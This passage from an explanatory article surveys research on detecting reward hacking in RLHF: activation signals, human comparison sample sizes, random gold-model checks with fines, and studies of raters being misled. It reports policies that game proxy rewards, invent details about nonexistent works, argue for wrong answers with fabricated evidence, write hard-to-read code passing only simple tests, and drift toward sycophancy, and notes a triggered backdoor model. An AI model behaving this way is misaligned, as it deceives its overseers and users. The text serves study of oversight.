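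The researchers also used the share of outliers to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 policy against an ordinary reward model. In GPT-4 evaluations, the resulting policy was much better than one trained without early stopping and also better than one trained with a KL penalty. This is direct evidence that the signal can be a useful warning. But many stopping points would improve on a run that has already overoptimized, so a comparison with stopping at a fixed step would be more informative.

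The second signal is the policy's activations. For each of 100 prompts, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compares eight answers labeled by hand as hacked with eight labeled as normal. It averages each answer's last-layer activations over its tokens, then measures the cosine similarity between these averages, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The mean similarity was 0.67 among hacked answers, 0.75 among normal answers and 0.45 between the two groups.

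Here the researchers used their own judgment as the standard instead of a gold model. The difference between the groups is large, but the paper reports no detection or false-alarm rate. Hacked answers may also have similar activations only because they contain similar text, such as the same apology, which a word search could find.

To teach the reward model to use these activations, the method trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. These preference labels come from the reward model itself, so they add no outside evidence about quality. In the length example, the longest answer would always be labeled as preferred. The method still improved win rates measured with AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4, which suggests that activations contain useful information about quality.

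### What a few human comparisons add

A small number of human judgments can show whether quality is rising or falling, which no internal signal can do. Suppose people compare 225-word answers with 150-word answers from an earlier version of the policy. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer answer an 82% chance of winning if quality keeps rising and an 18% chance if it falls. About 17 comparisons are enough to distinguish either case from a tie.

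Most changes are smaller and need more data. Let p be the true rate at which the new policy wins. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

independent comparisons.

| True win rate | Difference from 50% | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 190 |
| 55% | 5 points | 780 |
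| 52% | 2 points | 4,900 |
| 51% | 1 point | 19,600 |

A decline takes as many comparisons to detect as an improvement of the same size, so detecting a win rate of 45% also takes about 780. Halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A developer who runs ten checks can keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% by lowering the significance level to 0.5% per test, but each test for a five-point difference then takes about 1,330 comparisons.

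People should compare the policy's answers with those of a recent version of the policy, not the initial one. In the best-of-n version of the length example, quality peaks at about 150 words and falls to 2.4 at 181 words. That is still above the initial 2.0, so people comparing these answers with the initial policy's would see an improvement even though quality has dropped from its peak.

Internal signals are useful for choosing which answers people should compare. Suppose 10% of answers have a new trait that makes them lose 75% of comparisons with the earlier policy's answers, and the rest are as good as the earlier policy's. The overall win rate is 47.5%, which takes about 3,100 comparisons to distinguish from 50%. If a detector picks out the answers with the new trait, about 29 comparisons of those are enough. The detector only has to identify the trait as new, because the comparisons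 test whether it is harmful.

Outside evidence doesn't always require raters. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues asked policies about roughly 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist, so the only honest reply was that the policy could not verify them. The initial policies invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. After reinforcement learning against a Qwen proxy, they did so in 97% to 100%. Policies trained against a Llama proxy did so in 17% and 30%, but they stopped answering most ordinary factual questions. A developer therefore needs to ask both kinds of question to distinguish honesty from a general refusal to answer.

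New labels can also go back into training, as in the repeated labeling rounds described earlier.

### Random gold checks during training

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the gold model checks a random sample of answers during training, using a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy. An unchecked answer received its proxy score as usual. A checked answer received

gold score − F × max(0, proxy score − gold score − τ)

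where F is the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance, set so that 10% of the initial policy's answers exceeded it. If an answer has a proxy score of 3 and a gold score of 1, and τ is 1, its reward is −4 with F = 5 and −49 with F = 50.

The researchers varied p, the probability of a check, but kept p × F at 1 so that an answer's expected fine stayed the same. Because the checks had changed the training reward, the gold score was no longer a neutral measure of the result, so two Gemma judges compared each final policy with the initial one on 300 prompts.

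| Answers checked | Fine (F) | Checks over the whole run | Win rate against the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 15,400 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% |

Frequent checks with mild fines worked better than rare checks with severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 points for every tenfold increase in the probability of a check (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Checking 2% of answers cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20, but the answers barely improved according to the judges.

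Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in training. For an answer that exceeds the tolerance by 1 point, the fine averages 1 at either checking rate, but its standard deviation is 7 when 2% of answers are checked and 2 when 20% are. With 2% checks, only about one of the 512 answers in each step was fined at the start of training, and that answer could dominate the update.

More checks also put more gold scores into the reward, which could improve the policy even without fines. When the researchers checked 5% of answers, the win rate was 70.8% with fines and 68.0% without them, so the fines seem to matter more than the gold scores at that rate. The researchers did not run this comparison at 20%, where gold scores make up more of the reward.

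The experiment held the expected fine constant across check rates but not the number of checks, so checking more often also required more gold scores. Compared with no checks, the win rate rose by almost 0.3 points per thousand checks at the 5% rate and by about 0.1 at the other two rates. If humans did the 61,400 checks at the 20% rate, they would have to make nearly as many judgments as the whole Reddit dataset contains. The fine also requires a numerical gold score on the same scale as the proxy's, whereas people usually only say which of two answers is better.

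Two remedies that used no gold scores did worse than ordinary training. Rewarding the minimum of two proxies from different model families gave a win rate of 61.4%, and a length penalty gave 60.4%. The experiment covers one small policy and one proxy, with two runs for each of these remedies, but it supports spending at least part of the budget on outside checks.

### When the raters are misled

Fresh human labels help only if people can tell which answers are better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they can, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of the same size wrote programs.

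The researchers trained the question-answering policy against either a reward model made for the task or a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge whether answers were correct, with bonuses for correct judgments. The evaluators had 3 minutes per question and 10 minutes per program.

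| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments before RLHF | Wrong judgments after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. Evaluators judged answers from the policy trained with the task-specific reward model less accurately than chance. They accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. That policy had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Programs written after training were harder to read but still passed simple tests.

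Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's activations. The technique had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared, but it did no better than chance on the policies that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF. An internal signal that detects one kind of failure can therefore miss another.

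The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The results apply best to hurried raters, but much preference data comes from people who have little time or reason to check an answer.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimizing against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies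 when preference data produce this drift toward agreement, so that developers can check their reward models and how they collect feedback.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct a bias that raters share. Suppose careful judges would prefer a new policy in 45% of comparisons, but hurried raters prefer it in 55%. With 780 comparisons by hurried raters, a developer has an 80% chance of wrongly concluding that the policy improved, and with 4,900 the wrong conclusion is almost certain. The answer key for the passage questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Judgments like these cost far more per label, but about 780 of them would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the decline.
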